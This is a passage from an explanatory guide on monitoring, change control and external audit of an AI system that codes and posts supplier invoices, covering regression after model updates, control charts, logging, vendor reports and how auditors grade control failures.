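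An average can also improve while some answers get worse. When Yu and colleagues moved from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 with the first prompt, exact matches rose, but 5.7% of ratings went from right to wrong. For the GPT update, the figure was 28%. The paper describes this as a share of the old model's correct ratings, but its accuracy figures are consistent only with a share of all ratings. In that case, nearly half of the ratings the old model got right were wrong after the update.

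Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found the same pattern in openly available models with 7–9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose with each of five updates within a model family, but on a small programming test, each update also broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 solutions that the old version had got right. The new model's confidence poorly predicted which answers an update had broken. On multiple-choice questions, its AUROC was 0.82–0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly, but 0.59–0.63 across all questions.

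At the invoice company, an update might correct 80 of the 130 monthly errors and introduce 60 new ones. The total would fall to 110, but clerks who have learned where the old model goes wrong may overlook the new errors.

Vendors can also change a model without giving it a new name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model, at ten providers for more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities of the first token each model might return, and compared the averages over one 24-hour window with those over the next:

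S = (1/m) × Σ |a₁ − a₂|

Here m is the number of tokens, and a₁ and a₂ are a token's average log probabilities in the two windows. The researchers flagged a change when S rose far above its normal level for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said it makes changes regularly. The method doesn't show whether a change reduced accuracy, and it works only where the provider reveals probabilities.

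Changes to the software around a model can affect its output as much as changes to the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three product changes, including a lower default setting for how much the model reasons and an instruction to write less, and reports that the underlying model stayed the same. Anthropic says its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, so a customer's small test set could easily miss something similar.

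A different answer doesn't prove that anything has changed, though. Khatchadourian and Franco (*LLM Output Drift*, 2025) ran financial tasks 16 times with settings meant to remove randomness. Two small models gave identical output every time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B scored only 12.5% for consistency (95% interval 3.5% to 36%). This measure counts any difference in wording, so a low score doesn't show that the figures changed. The researchers work for IBM, which makes one of the two consistent models. Still, the company should learn how much its system's answers normally vary before it blames an update.

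### What the usual measures can hide

Emett and colleagues suggest measures for each type of AI use, and six of them suit the invoice process.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate by document type | Wrong invoices in a random sample, as a share of those checked | One supplier's new template within a large group |
| Share sent to review | Invoices in the queue, as a share of all invoices | More doubtful scans offset by more clean PDFs |
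| Override rate | Invoices that clerks change, as a share of those they review | Whether the AI improved or the clerks stopped looking |
| Reversal rate | Entries that someone later cancels or corrects, as a share of those posted | Errors that nobody has found yet |
| Age of the exception queue | Days since each open item arrived | A few very old items behind a low average |
| Distribution of confidence scores | Share of invoices in each range of scores | Errors the model is confident about |

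A change in the mix of documents can look like a change in the AI's performance. Suppose the AI gets 10% of scanned invoices and 0.37% of other invoices wrong, and scans are a tenth of all invoices. The overall error rate is 1.3%. If scans become a fifth of all invoices, it rises to 2.3%, even though the AI handles each type as well as before.

Reversals come late because someone has to notice the error first, and a closer search for errors can raise the reversal rate even when accuracy hasn't changed. Accountants also routinely reverse many accruals the following month, so the company should exclude those reversals from the rate.

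The average age of items in a queue is easy to misread. If 95 exceptions are one day old and five are 40 days old, the average is about three days, but those five could be the largest invoices of the month. The number and value of items older than ten days would be more informative.

Confidence scores are available immediately and cost nothing to collect. A sudden shift can reveal a new template or a vendor update on the day it happens. It can't show whether accuracy rose or fell, so the company has to check invoices to find out.

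### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Clerks at the invoice company review 3,000 invoices a month, of which 95 are wrong. If they catch 70% of the errors and wrongly change one correct invoice in 500, they change about 72 invoices, an override rate of 2.4%. Suppose the rate then falls to 1.2%, or 36 invoices.

A total of 36 changes could mean that the model has improved or that the clerks have become careless. If the queue holds 43 errors and the clerks still catch 70% of them, they would correct 30, miss 13 and spoil six correct invoices. If the queue holds 95 errors and their catch rate has fallen to 32%, they would also make 36 changes but miss 65 errors.

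To find out whether the model has improved or the clerks have become careless, the company can draw 300 random invoices from those the clerks approved unchanged and have someone else code them without seeing the AI's answers. The sample should contain about one error if the model has improved and about seven if the clerks have become careless. The second reviewer will miss some errors too, but the gap is wide enough that the company can usually tell the two cases apart. If the result is unclear, the company can plant errors to measure the clerks' catch rate directly.

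### A control chart for the invoice process

A control chart shows whether a month's result is unusual or within normal random variation. Each month, the company draws 300 random invoices after the automatic checks but before the clerks' review. A sample taken after review would combine the performance of the AI and the clerks, so a worse model could go unnoticed if the clerks were more careful that month.

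The expected error rate, or baseline, is 1.3%, which is about four errors in 300. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations (three sigma) above the baseline:

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.013 and n = 300, the standard deviation is 0.65 percentage points and the limit is about 3.3%, or 9.8 errors, so ten errors raise an alarm. The posting policy's separate limit of five errors applies to a sample of invoices that the AI posts alone, where one or two errors are normal.

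If the true error rate stays at 1.3%, the monthly sample will contain ten or more errors in only about 0.65% of months, or once in 13 years. A threshold high enough to make false alarms this rare is also slow to detect a real increase. If the error rate doubles to 2.6%, the sample will contain 7.8 errors on average and will reach ten in only about one month in four, so the alarm will come, on average, in the fourth month.

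If errors double among both the unreviewed invoices and those in the queue, about 127 wrong invoices a month reach the ledger instead of 64. On the same rough assumptions as before, 127 a month comes to $1.52 million a year, slightly above materiality. Because of the delay, about 250 additional wrong invoices will typically have reached the ledger by the time of the alarm.

The chart also depends on a good baseline. One month's sample is too small to set it, but twelve months of samples with a 1.3% error rate narrow the estimate to about 0.9–1.7%. If the AI was already performing badly in those months, the limit will be too high. The chart detects only changes, so a constant error rate that is too high will never raise an alarm.

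### Detecting a change sooner

The company can lower the limit, check more invoices or add up evidence from several months. The last option is a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and which Chauvin and colleagues suggest as an alternative for monitoring vendors' models. For the invoice company, the sum after month t could be:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 6)

Here xₜ is the number of errors in that month's sample. The 6 lies between the 3.9 errors expected normally and the 7.8 expected if the error rate doubles. In a normal month the sum usually falls back to zero, but a run of bad months pushes it up. If the alarm level is 5, samples with 8, 7 and 8 errors give sums of 2, 3 and 5. The sum reaches the alarm level in the third month, although none of the samples had as many as ten errors.

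| Alarm rule | Invoices checked a month | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten errors | 300 | 13 years | 3.9 months |
| Eight errors | 300 | 1.9 years | 1.9 months |
| Eight errors two months running | 300 | 44 years | 5.6 months |
| CUSUM of 5 | 300 | 19 years | 3.3 months |
| 28 errors | 1,200 | 30 years | 1.3 months |

With samples this small, a CUSUM chart helps only a little. Checking 1,200 invoices helps much more, but at $6 each it costs $7,200 a month instead of $1,800. A cheaper option is to check 300 invoices and, if reviewers find eight errors, check another 900 straight away. If the error rate stayed the same, the company would need the larger sample about once every two years.

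These figures assume that errors occur independently. If a supplier's new template causes 200 errors at once, the sample will contain about six more errors than usual, and the chart will probably raise an alarm the same month. The clerks may notice the repeated error sooner.

### The missing accrual

Checking the accounts can reveal a missing cost that has no invoice, which sampling invoices cannot do. COSO's accounting team discovered that its AI had stopped recording a monthly cost after the supplier switched to quarterly bills. The team found the omission in its month-end variance analysis, which compares recorded amounts with expected amounts.

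Besides adding the billing-pattern alerts and variance limits, the team had the controller review the AI's accrual logic at every close. The alerts are likely to work fastest because they can trigger before month-end.

Suppose the supplier is a cleaning company that charges $30,000 a month (the guidance gives no amounts). If its invoice were missing, the invoice company's total costs would fall only from $10 million to $9.97 million, which nobody would notice, but its costs for that supplier would fall from $30,000 to zero. The company should compare amounts by supplier or account, and check them against contracts and budgets as well as last month's figures. If it uses only last month's figures, a cost that is missing for two months in a row will start to look normal.

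Random sampling can detect errors that a variance check misses because they are spread across many accounts. If the AI miscodes 200 invoices worth $200,000 in total and spreads them over 50 accounts, the average account is wrong by only $4,000, which a variance check probably wouldn't flag.

### When results should trigger a change

A measure is of little use unless someone has decided what to do when it gets worse. In COSO's expense-monitoring example, a fall in the model's monthly precision or recall below a set threshold triggers retraining. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are improper, and recall is the share of improper claims that the model flags. If the model flags 100 claims, 80 of them correctly, and there are 160 improper claims in total, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%.

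Precision is easy to measure because people investigate the flagged claims anyway. To measure recall, the company must also check a random sample of claims that the model didn't flag. If it skips that step, a model that flags only the most obvious fraud will seem to be getting better.

A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but it can revise the prompt, add examples or return to an earlier version. It can apply the same side-by-side test and sign-offs to these changes that COSO's example requires after retraining.

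In another example, Emett and colleagues retrain or roll back a forecasting model only if its errors exceed the tolerance for two consecutive periods. This avoids reacting to one odd month, but the alarm table shows the drawback of the same delay in the invoice process. Waiting two months is reasonable for a forecast that people review, but too long for a system that posts to the ledger on its own.

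Retraining isn't always the right response, because the scanner may be faulty or the AI may be following an outdated policy document. Emett and colleagues recommend logging each problem, its cause, the correction and the later test results. They also suggest that the company agree in advance on a playbook of standard responses to common failures.

### What to log for each output

In March, the AI codes a $4,000 bill as building repairs. The following January, the auditor asks why. To answer, the company needs a record of:

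- **The input:** the original invoice, the text that the model received, and any contracts or policies it consulted, with their versions.
- **The instructions:** the full prompt, including the system message that users don't see.
- **The system:** the model version, settings and any plug-ins or other tools it used.
- **The result:** the output, its confidence score, and which checks it passed or failed.
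- **The review:** who reviewed it and when, what she changed and why, or which rule let the AI post it alone.

Most of these items come from COSO's guidance, which compares the record to a bill of materials. Khatchadourian and Franco also save the version of the document collection so they can reconstruct a decision after the source documents change.

The company should store the output as well as the means to reproduce it. By January, the vendor may have withdrawn the March model, and even the same model could give a different answer. An AI's explanation of its answer is useful but isn't proof. Yu and colleagues used a model to sort the new errors that appeared between versions of Gemini Flash. It attributed about 18% of those made with the multi-question prompt to final scores that contradicted sound reasoning.

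Logs can create a privacy problem. A sole trader's invoice may contain a home address and bank details, and a medical bill may identify a patient. Emett and colleagues call for a retention and encryption plan but give no retention periods. Tax and accounting law generally requires companies to keep financial records for years, while privacy laws such as the GDPR forbid keeping personal data longer than necessary.

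It therefore makes sense to keep one copy of each invoice in the existing archive and put only its reference number and version in the log. The company can restrict access to the prompts and text, remove personal details that don't affect the accounting, and set a deletion date for each type of record, but it must keep enough to explain the March entry. Emett and colleagues want enough documentation to show what the company evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, but not so much that it defeats the purpose of using AI.

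### Controlling changes

The measures above show whether the AI's answers stay reliable. IT general controls cover access and changes to the technology. BDO lists five types of components that these controls may need to cover, depending on how the company uses AI.

| Component | In the invoice process | A change that needs control |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor's model that reads and codes invoices | The vendor releases or withdraws a version |
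| Data pipelines | The scanning software and the feed of purchase orders | An update changes how the scanner reads tables |
| Orchestration software | The program that moves invoices between steps | Someone alters which invoices skip the queue |
| AI agents | The agent that posts to the ledger | Someone gives it permission to edit suppliers |
| Enterprise AI platform | An accounting suite with its own model and agents | The supplier switches on a new AI feature |

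The company and its service providers may each perform some of the controls. An agent can be part of the accounting software, work through its screens as an employee would, or connect directly through an API. BDO wants auditors to check that the company's access reviews cover agents in all these cases. A review that lists only employees would miss the agents.

Prompts, thresholds and the documents an AI consults also need version histories and a way to restore earlier versions. Changing a document can affect the AI's output as much as changing a threshold. If a manager raises the equipment limit in the accounting policy from $5,000 to $10,000, an AI that consults the policy may start coding equipment purchases differently the same day. A fixed rule that still uses $5,000 would then conflict with the AI's coding. The owner of the policy should tell the owner of the AI before the change takes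 effect.

Before switching versions, the company should run the same test cases through both and compare the answers one by one. Suppose the new version corrects nine of the old version's errors on 300 difficult invoices and makes three new ones. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 7% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Someone should also read the three new errors. If they all come from one supplier, the company could adopt the new version and send that supplier's invoices to a clerk.

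*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, says that changing the model and the prompt together is riskiest, and recommends testing each change alone before combining them. The GPT update had opposite effects on Yu and colleagues' two prompts, which supports this advice, because testing only the combination wouldn't show which change had helped or hurt.

The company should also stay on one model version where the vendor allows it, and ask for a contract clause that requires notice of changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends fixed versions, new tests after even minor updates, and canary cases, which are inputs kept the same to reveal a change in behaviour. The invoice company could run the same 50 old invoices every morning. If one or two answers normally differ from the day before and suddenly 12 do, the system has probably changed, because the invoices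 haven't. The canaries can't detect a supplier's new template, so the company still needs to check samples of current mail.

The morning test should cover format as well as content. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, which could stop the next program from reading it. It also found that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that a silent change to the vendor's infrastructure was the cause, though ordinary variation could also explain it.

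Going back to an old version also needs testing. In Yu and colleagues' study, updating from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of ratings from right to wrong, but going back turned 21.8% from right to wrong because it undid the new version's improvements. The invoice company should therefore keep testing the old version on recent invoices and confirm with the vendor how long it will be available.

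## What auditors ask to see and how they judge failures

By the end of the year, the invoice company has logs, monthly accuracy samples, clerks' corrections and a signed posting policy. Its external auditor must decide whether these records show that the controls worked. If the company's shares trade in the United States, she follows AS 2201 and gives an opinion on its controls as a whole. The PCAOB doesn't require her to prove that each control works, so she can gather more evidence where the risk is high and less elsewhere.

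### Finding every use of AI

*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs wants auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, whether directly in accounting or indirectly through other parts of the business. For example, if the warehouse uses AI to read delivery notes, the matching step in the invoice process also depends on that AI, even if nobody in the accounts department knows about it.

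Auditors usually start by asking for an inventory of the company's AI tools. COSO's sample entry for an invoice extraction tool lists the tool's owner, purpose, data sources, model, hosting and importance. These inventories are often incomplete. According to KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance*, a July 2026 report on the issues facing finance chiefs, most finance departments can manage the AI they know about but have no reliable way to account for all the AI in use. External auditors now ask directly whether AI is used in financial reporting, and some companies have to answer in quarterly attestations.

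An auditor can compare the inventory with records the company keeps for other reasons. Software bills and expense claims show who is paying for AI tools. The ledger shows which user accounts post entries, and an account that posts 330 entries a day, some of them at night, is probably run by software rather than a clerk.

### Choosing which controls to test

For each use, management decides whether it relies on the AI as evidence that a control works, and the auditor checks that decision. She then chooses the controls that matter most to her conclusion and can skip any that duplicate others. For the 3,000 invoices in the queue, she can test the clerks' review. Nobody reviews the other 7,000 before posting, so for those she has to test the checks at each stage, the posting limits, and the monthly accuracy samples.

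The PCAOB allows a higher-level control to make some of this unnecessary if the control is precise enough to catch a material error by itself. The controller's monthly comparison of costs by supplier isn't precise enough to replace the accuracy samples, because it misses small errors spread over many accounts.

The accounting firm EisnerAmper expects auditors to increasingly refer to COSO's guidance when they evaluate controls over AI. EY reads that guidance as requiring evidence of how AI shapes a judgement, not only a check of the final output. This evidence matters most for estimates. If an AI suggests that a machine will last eight years, the figure may look reasonable, but the auditor needs to know which facts the AI used and whether the accountant considered other figures. Checking the output is usually enough for an invoice total, because it has a right answer.

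### Following invoices from arrival to ledger

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows a transaction from its origin until it appears in the company's records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. At each important step, she questions the people who do the work, watches them, inspects documents and redoes some of the checks. The PCAOB says these procedures are ordinarily enough to judge whether a control is well designed.

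At the invoice company she needs to follow several invoices, because they take different routes. She might choose a small bill that the AI posted alone, a scan that went to a clerk, and a large bill that the posting limit stopped. She also asks what happens when something goes wrong. If she asks a clerk why an invoice is in his queue and he says the screen doesn't show the reason, she has found a weakness in the design before testing any of his decisions.

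To judge whether the controls operated all year, she needs records. These are the main ones she would ask for:

| Control | Evidence of design | Evidence of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks at each stage | The rules, and a test showing which planted errors they catch | Rejected invoices, and what someone did about each |
| Monthly accuracy sample | A sample size based on materiality | All twelve samples, with the source documents and the reviewer's answers |
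| Clerks' review | Instructions on what to compare, and the clerks' qualifications | Corrections, reasons and results on planted errors |
| Posting without review | The signed policy, and the test behind the confidence threshold | The settings in force throughout the year, and any postings outside them |
| Change of model or prompt | A rule that nobody uses a new version before testing it | Every change, with its test results and approval |

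The second column alone is not enough, because a company can have an excellent policy and no record that anyone followed it. A ledger with no known errors is not enough either. The PCAOB says that an auditor can't infer that a control works from the absence of misstatements, so she has to test the control directly. If the AI made few mistakes that year, the ledger could be accurate even though the clerks approved every invoice without reading it.

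### Redoing the work

Re-performance ordinarily gives the strongest evidence. If an AI has assigned an invoice to an account, the auditor reads the invoice and the purchase order and chooses the account herself. Running the model again is a poor substitute because it may repeat the same error, so a matching answer shows only that the model is consistent.

The auditor also has to decide how far to trust the company's own measurements. Suppose the company's reviewer checked 300 invoices and found four errors. The auditor redoes 60 of the 296 he marked as correct and agrees with him every time. At 95% confidence, she still can't rule out that he missed as many as 12 errors. The sample would then contain 16 errors, for an error rate of 5.3% instead of 1.3%.

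A sample of 60 is therefore good evidence that the reviewer did his job reasonably well, but weak evidence that the AI's error rate is below 1%. If her conclusion depends on the rate being that low, she has to redo many more invoices. Redoing all 296 would take about 44 hours at nine minutes each.

Internal auditors could do part of this work. The PCAOB lets an external auditor use tests done by people who are competent and objective, but the riskier the control, the more testing she has to do herself. She can't use tests by someone with little objectivity, however skilled, which would normally rule out the employee who wrote the prompt, even though he may know the system better than anyone else in the company.

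### Why one test can be enough for a fixed rule

The accounting system stops any unreviewed posting above $17,000. To test this rule, the auditor can enter an invoice for $16,999, which should go through, and another for $17,001, which the system should stop. The program makes the same comparison every time, so if nobody has changed it, she can infer from these two invoices how it treated the other 84,000 unreviewed postings that year. Auditors call this a test of one, meaning one test for each kind of case.

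The PCAOB extends this reasoning to later years and calls the approach benchmarking. It reasons that fully automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. Once the auditor has tested a control to establish a baseline, she may conclude in the following years, without repeating the test, that it still works. Each year she must verify that the control hasn't changed, and she must keep testing the controls over program changes, access and computer operations, which must be effective.

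The baseline has to be re-established periodically. AS 2201 sets no interval, but the consulting firm Protiviti (2022) says three years is generally considered appropriate. It adds that high-risk areas such as revenue are often unsuitable for benchmarking. The PCAOB also warns that a control may depend on data outside the program, such as a table of interest rates, or on an assumption that stops being true. For example, a control designed only for positive amounts fails when credits begin to arrive.

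This reasoning is much weaker for the AI that chooses account codes. Its output can vary, so a model that is right 95% of the time has a 95% chance of passing a single test. Even if the model always gave the same answer to the same invoice, the auditor could infer little from one correct answer about how it would code the next supplier's invoice. She can see that $18,000 and $80,000 are the same case under the posting limit because she knows the rule, but she has no such rule for deciding which invoices are the same case for the model.

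The conditions for benchmarking are also hard to meet. The PCAOB looks for a control that can be matched to a defined program in a stable application, preferably with a report showing when the program was last compiled. An AI-generated account code depends on the model, the prompt and the documents the AI consults, and a vendor may change the model without notice.

The PCAOB says benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers access or modify the source code, because changes are then unlikely. The invoice company can't modify its rented model either, but the vendor does, so that reasoning doesn't apply.

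If a company ran a fixed copy of an openly available model on its own servers, last year's test would still be useful, provided this year's invoices were similar. But the baseline would be an error rate with a margin of uncertainty, and new suppliers could make it out of date. The auditor might reduce her testing but could hardly skip it.

KPMG describes another way to avoid the problem, in which some early adopters use AI to write ordinary program code. The code gives the same output every time, and auditors can test it in the usual way. For example, an AI could write a program that compares invoices with purchase orders. Someone would have to check the code once and control later changes to it. This approach suits tasks that a rule can handle, so it won't help much with a bill whose wording nobody has seen before.

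### Evidence for one day and for the whole year

The auditor gives her opinion on the company's controls as of the end of the financial year. To support that opinion, the controls must have worked for a sufficient period, which can be shorter than a year. If she also wants to rely on the controls to reduce her other testing of the financial statements, she needs evidence that they worked for the whole period she relies on them.

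Suppose the vendor replaces the model on 1 October and errors rise. The company notices on 1 November, returns to the old version and starts testing every new version before using it. By 31 December the new control has run for two months, so the auditor may be able to conclude that it is effective at year-end. She still can't rely on the AI for October and will have to check more of that month's invoices herself.

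AS 2201 doesn't specify how long a sufficient period is. The number of invoices is a poor guide to that length. The AI posts about 330 unreviewed invoices a day, so one day's output, if all correct, would be enough to support an error rate below 1%, but it wouldn't show how the AI handles month-end or suppliers who bill quarterly.

Auditors often test controls during the year and then update their results. The PCAOB says inquiry alone might be enough for the update when the risk is low. With a rented model, though, the accounts payable manager may not know whether anything has changed since June, so the auditor would do better to inspect the record of model versions and the accuracy samples from July onwards.

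### Where US regulators stand

The PCAOB's standards bind the auditor, but AS 2201 dates from 2007, long before companies used generative AI. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists planned staff guidance on how a company's use of AI, which the PCAOB currently calls "super intelligence", affects the audit, and on auditors' own use of AI. It gives no date for this guidance. A separate research project on technology could lead to new standards, guidance or only further research.

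Thomson Reuters reports that requests for clear guidance on the practical use of technology were one of five themes in 71 comment letters on the PCAOB's priorities. Meanwhile, the PCAOB has reorganised its enforcement staff. It announced five specialised units on 10 November 2026, including a Super Intelligence Unit, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026). Auditors may therefore have to answer questions about their work on AI before the guidance appears.

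SEC staff have been more specific about AI, but their remarks don't have the force of rules. According to KPMG, Anita Doutt of the chief accountant's office stressed explainable output and audit trails at a conference in December 2025. She also said that AI models change, so they need continuous monitoring where periodic checks would once have been enough. That goes further than AS 2201, which allows an auditor to test in June and update the result in December. Her colleague Nigel James emphasised clear policies and boards with enough expertise to assess the risks.

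In a December 2026 statement reported by the Turkish outlet A Para, the chief accountant said that opaque AI systems can create different risks from traditional software and insisted that there must always be a person behind the numbers. This requirement could mean that a person must review AI output, or only that a named person must answer for it. The second reading fits better with the rest of the statement, which emphasizes management's responsibility. If so, the invoice company can let AI post 7,000 invoices without review, but its finance chief can't blame the vendor for the errors.

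### The FRC on testing and review

The FRC's March 2026 guidance shows what one regulator considers adequate checking, but the FRC wrote it for audit firms, so it doesn't specify what a company's auditor will accept.

The FRC separates three risks: the output may be wrong, someone may misuse a correct output, or the firm's method may fail to meet auditing standards even when the tool works and staff use it as intended. In its hypothetical example of misuse, a tool finds and summarises leases in contracts, and an auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contract and overlooks other obligations. The invoice company's controller could make a similar mistake by reading "no exceptions" on a dashboard as proof that every invoice is right, when it means only that no invoice triggered a rule.

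The FRC lists four defences against wrong output: system design, certification, training and rules for staff, and human review. How much of each a firm needs depends on how strong the others are. If a tool consistently does well in tests and trained staff use it properly, the firm may review its output less extensively. This is the clearest support from a regulator for the idea that testing can replace some review.

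The invoice company could use this argument only to a limited extent. The FRC describes reducing review, not eliminating it, and suggests that some measures from each of the four groups may be appropriate for every tool. It gives no figures for the balance between the groups. Its guidance also assumes that the output's users are auditors, who are trained to doubt it.

The FRC also accepts that a less accurate method can sometimes reduce risk more than a more accurate one. Suppose an auditor could either read 300 of 10,000 contracts or have an AI read all of them. Even if she catches every error in the 300, she will find only about 3% of the total, far fewer than an AI that catches 60% of the errors across all 10,000. But the AI's result for each contract is less conclusive than hers, and the FRC warns that it may be impossible to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically.

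### Automated controls or human review

In December 2025, KPMG expected companies to shift gradually from relying heavily on human review to using more automated controls as their confidence in AI grew. Its July 2026 report suggests that this shift has barely begun. Most finance leaders think they can manage AI that supports human decisions, but see AI that carries out controls by itself as a challenge for current audit frameworks. They want a person in the loop for almost every use, and AI is still largely excluded from journal entries and preparing financial statements. KPMG bases this on its contact with clients and doesn't say how many shared each view.

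The caution makes sense as a way to get through an audit. Auditors know how to test a clerk's review, but it is hard to demonstrate a system to an outsider when it may answer the same question differently next time. A person may also notice a problem that nobody designed a test for, such as a supplier whose address is an empty lot.

But evidence familiar to auditors isn't necessarily strong. A clerk's approval shows that he clicked a button, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that he may have missed most of the errors. An automated check with a measured catch rate of 80% can be better evidence than the signature of a clerk whose catch rate is unknown. The comparison changes if the company also measures how many planted errors its clerks catch. An auditor who accepts signatures but demands statistics for software applies a double standard and may push the company towards the weaker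 control.

Surveys give some idea of how ready companies are. Deloitte cites figures showing that 25% of organisations have a fully implemented AI governance programme and 21% have mature governance for autonomous agents. NewsBreak's *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* reports that BDO's audit survey found AI is now used in the estimates and judgements that external auditors review, and that confidence in it is growing faster than the documentation needed to support it. These surveys measure what companies say about their governance, but not how often controls over AI pass or fail an audit. Inspection results would be more useful for that.

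### Reports and certificates from vendors

Because the invoice company rents its model, the vendor runs some of the controls that matter. The auditor usually can't test those herself, so she looks for a report by the vendor's own auditor. A Type 1 report describes the controls and their design, while a Type 2 report also includes tests of whether they operated over a period. The PCAOB says that a report without such tests provides no evidence that the controls operated effectively.

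| Document | What it covers | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1, Type 2 | The vendor's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting | Whether the AI codes this company's invoices correctly |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Security and, where the vendor includes them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Whether the controls cover the risks to the customer's accounts |
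| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's system for managing AI, such as policies, roles and risk assessments | Whether a particular control worked or a particular output was right |

The SOC 1 report is the most relevant to financial reporting, but the auditor has to read it closely. If a vendor's report covers the twelve months to 30 September and the vendor replaces its model in October, the report does not cover the new model. The PCAOB then expects the auditor to ask management what has changed since the report and to consider gathering more evidence.

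Even if it covers the right period, a standard SOC 1 report may not address all the risks of AI agents that vendors build into accounting software, in KPMG's view. The vendor may mention agents explicitly or include them in general statements about the whole system. If the vendor rents its model from another firm whose controls are outside the report, the company would need that firm's report too.

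"Processing integrity" in a SOC 2 report concerns whether the system processes data completely and accurately enough to meet the vendor's objectives, which doesn't guarantee accurate answers. A vendor that promises only to return a response to every request can meet that objective even when the response names the wrong account.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that an outside body found that a vendor's management system meets the standard. KPMG says that vendors' AI certificates in general are useful for assessing a supplier, but usually don't address the specific points in a process where financial reporting can go wrong. It recommends looking at the certificate's scope, the certifying body's reputation and any limitations.

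Most SOC 1 reports also list controls that the vendor assumes its customers perform, known as complementary user entity controls. The vendor might assume that each customer reviews output with low confidence scores and restricts who can change prompts. If the invoice company does neither, it can't rely on the vendor's controls to achieve their purpose. KPMG expects these customer controls, performed by people, to matter more as vendors add AI to their products.

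The company therefore still has to control access to its settings, test new versions on its own invoices, compare output with source documents and deal with exceptions. It also has to check that the vendor returned a record for every invoice the company sent.

These controls can partly make up for a poor report. The PCAOB lets an auditor test a customer's controls over the vendor's work, such as independently redoing selected items or reconciling the vendor's output with source documents. The invoice company's monthly accuracy sample is one such control. It is better evidence of the accuracy of account codes than any of the three documents in the table.

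### When a wrong answer is a failed control

Suppose the AI reads a $1,600 bill as $16,000. The comparison with the purchase order catches the error, and a clerk corrects the amount. The control worked even though the AI's output was badly wrong.

Suppose the AI posts a $300 bill to the wrong account and nobody notices. A control missed this error, but it can still be effective. The PCAOB tolerates some deviations, and the company set its limit at 1% because it expected some errors.

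A single failure of a fixed rule is more worrying than one wrong account code among 300, which is normal for the model. If the accounting system lets through an unreviewed posting of $18,000 despite a $17,000 limit, the auditor should investigate immediately. A working program would never do this, so the auditor should suspect that someone has changed the limit or found a way around it.

COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change for AI, as companies set tolerances for accuracy, bias and other qualities instead of a single pass mark. The invoice company might allow an error rate of up to 1% but no postings outside the limits and no untested model versions. The auditor would then check each tolerance separately, so good accuracy couldn't make up for an untested version.

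Auditors can't tell from the company's tolerances alone whether the control is good enough for an audit. A limit of 3% would allow 210 wrong invoices a month among the 7,000, or about $2.5 million a year on the usual rough assumptions. The company could therefore stay within its limit and still misstate its accounts by more than the $1.5 million materiality threshold. A breach of the limit on bias, however, might be serious for the company without affecting the financial statements.

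### The three grades

When a control does fail, the auditor has to judge how serious the failure is. US standards distinguish three grades:

- **Deficiency:** the design or operation of a control doesn't allow employees to prevent or detect misstatements in time.
- **Significant deficiency:** the problem is less severe than a material weakness but deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting.
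- **Material weakness:** there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time.

A company with even one material weakness can't call its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) effective. The severity of a control deficiency depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has happened. The auditor doesn't have to calculate a probability, and a "reasonable possibility" can be less than probable.

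The auditor must also consider deficiencies in combination, because several small ones affecting the same account can add up to a material weakness. Other controls can reduce a deficiency's severity, but only if they are precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material.

### Two failures at the invoice company

A supplier sends the same $8,000 invoice twice. On one copy, the AI reads a zero in the invoice number as the letter O, so the duplicate check treats the copies as different invoices. The supplier has two open orders for $8,000, so each copy matches an order. The company pays twice, and the supplier returns the extra $8,000 a month later.

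This is a deficiency in design, because the check worked as intended but couldn't handle a misread character. The auditor grades it by estimating the largest misstatement it could cause. If suppliers send 50 duplicates a month, averaging $1,000, and the check misses them all, the company would record $600,000 of false costs in a year. Adding the $760,000 of misstatement expected from other errors brings the total to $1.36 million, which is still below materiality. She would probably call it a deficiency, or a significant deficiency if suppliers seemed to be sending duplicates on purpose.

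In the other case, the ledger looks normal at year-end and nobody has found an error. But the employee who ran the monthly accuracy sample changed jobs in July, and no one took over. In October the vendor replaced the model, and the company started using the new version without testing it.

The auditor again asks what could have gone wrong. If the new model's error rate on unreviewed invoices were 5%, about 1,050 wrong invoices would reach the ledger from October to December. Together with about 660 other errors over the year, they would total about $1.7 million, which is above materiality. The clerks wouldn't see the 1,050 invoices, and the controller's comparison by supplier would miss errors spread over many accounts. An untested update could plausibly cause errors on this scale, so the auditor has good grounds to report a material weakness.

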